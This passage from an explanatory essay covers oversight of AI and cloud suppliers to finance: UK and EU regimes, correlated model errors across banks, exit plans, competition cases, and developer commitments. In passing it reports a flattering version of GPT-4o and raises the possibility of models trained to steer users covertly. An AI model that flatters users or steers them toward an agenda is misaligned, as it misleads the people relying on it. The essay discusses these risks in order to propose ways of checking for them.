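Britain has a similar regime. On 13 July 2026 its regulators began to oversee Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as "critical third parties". A parliamentary committee had recommended designating AI as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), but the first four are all cloud companies, though some also sell AI models. The oversight covers only services that are systemically important to finance, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, so it wouldn't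 cover the advice that Gemini gives the public. The government can add other suppliers later, based partly on how many financial firms they serve.

Both regimes mainly address interruptions, which are a real problem. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures don't show how many incidents involved AI.

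A model could also fail without any interruption in service, by misjudging the same loans at fifty banks. A list of suppliers can help supervisors decide where to look for such errors, but it doesn't identify the wrong answers. To look for those, supervisors could send every bank the same few hundred invented loan applications and compare the decisions. If banks with supposedly separate systems all approved the same bad loans, supervisors would have found a shared error before it cost anyone money.

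### Exit plans and competition

Rules can also prepare firms to do without a supplier. DORA requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to cover business continuity, moving data elsewhere and the right to terminate, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains. In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors set out how they expect firms to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. Their statement focuses on cybersecurity and places no new legal duties on AI developers.

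An exit plan depends on a backup that works. If a bank's main system and its backup run on the same model, suspending that model would stop both. Even a bank with an unrelated backup could struggle if its staff had never used it. Firms could test their readiness by switching to the backup for a day every few months and by making some decisions without AI. This would take time and probably lead to a few worse decisions, but it would also maintain skills that people need when the adviser is wrong. Members of the public who rely on a chatbot have no comparable protection.

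Competition authorities have started to consider AI assistants, mostly through cases about web search. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The next month Britain's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority impose special rules on the company. The designation covered AI-written answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant.

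Measures that make it easier for rivals to reach users can reduce an operator's power, but they don't make the rivals' advice any different. Competition could encourage flattery, since users tend to like it. A regulator who wants separate failures would also need to find out which models, training data and data centres the competitors share.

### What developers promise

Some AI developers acknowledge the problem in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that copies of a model make "highly correlated" choices and that "consistent mistakes compound". It asks Claude to help people reason for themselves and to be wary of making their views more alike. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". A 2025 version also rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled"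 exclusion or manipulation.

Outsiders can check some of this by asking a chatbot about a disputed question hundreds of times, from accounts with different histories, and seeing whether it presents more than one side. They can also repeat the questions every day to detect changes the company hasn't announced. After the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, so a sudden unexplained change in ChatGPT's replies would be a reason to question the company.

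Outsiders can't tell from the replies alone whether an operator trained its model to favour something, or how many users changed their plans as a result. Finding out would take a randomised experiment inside the product, with consenting users. Only the operator can easily run one on a large scale, and neither document requires it to let independent researchers run one or to publish their findings.
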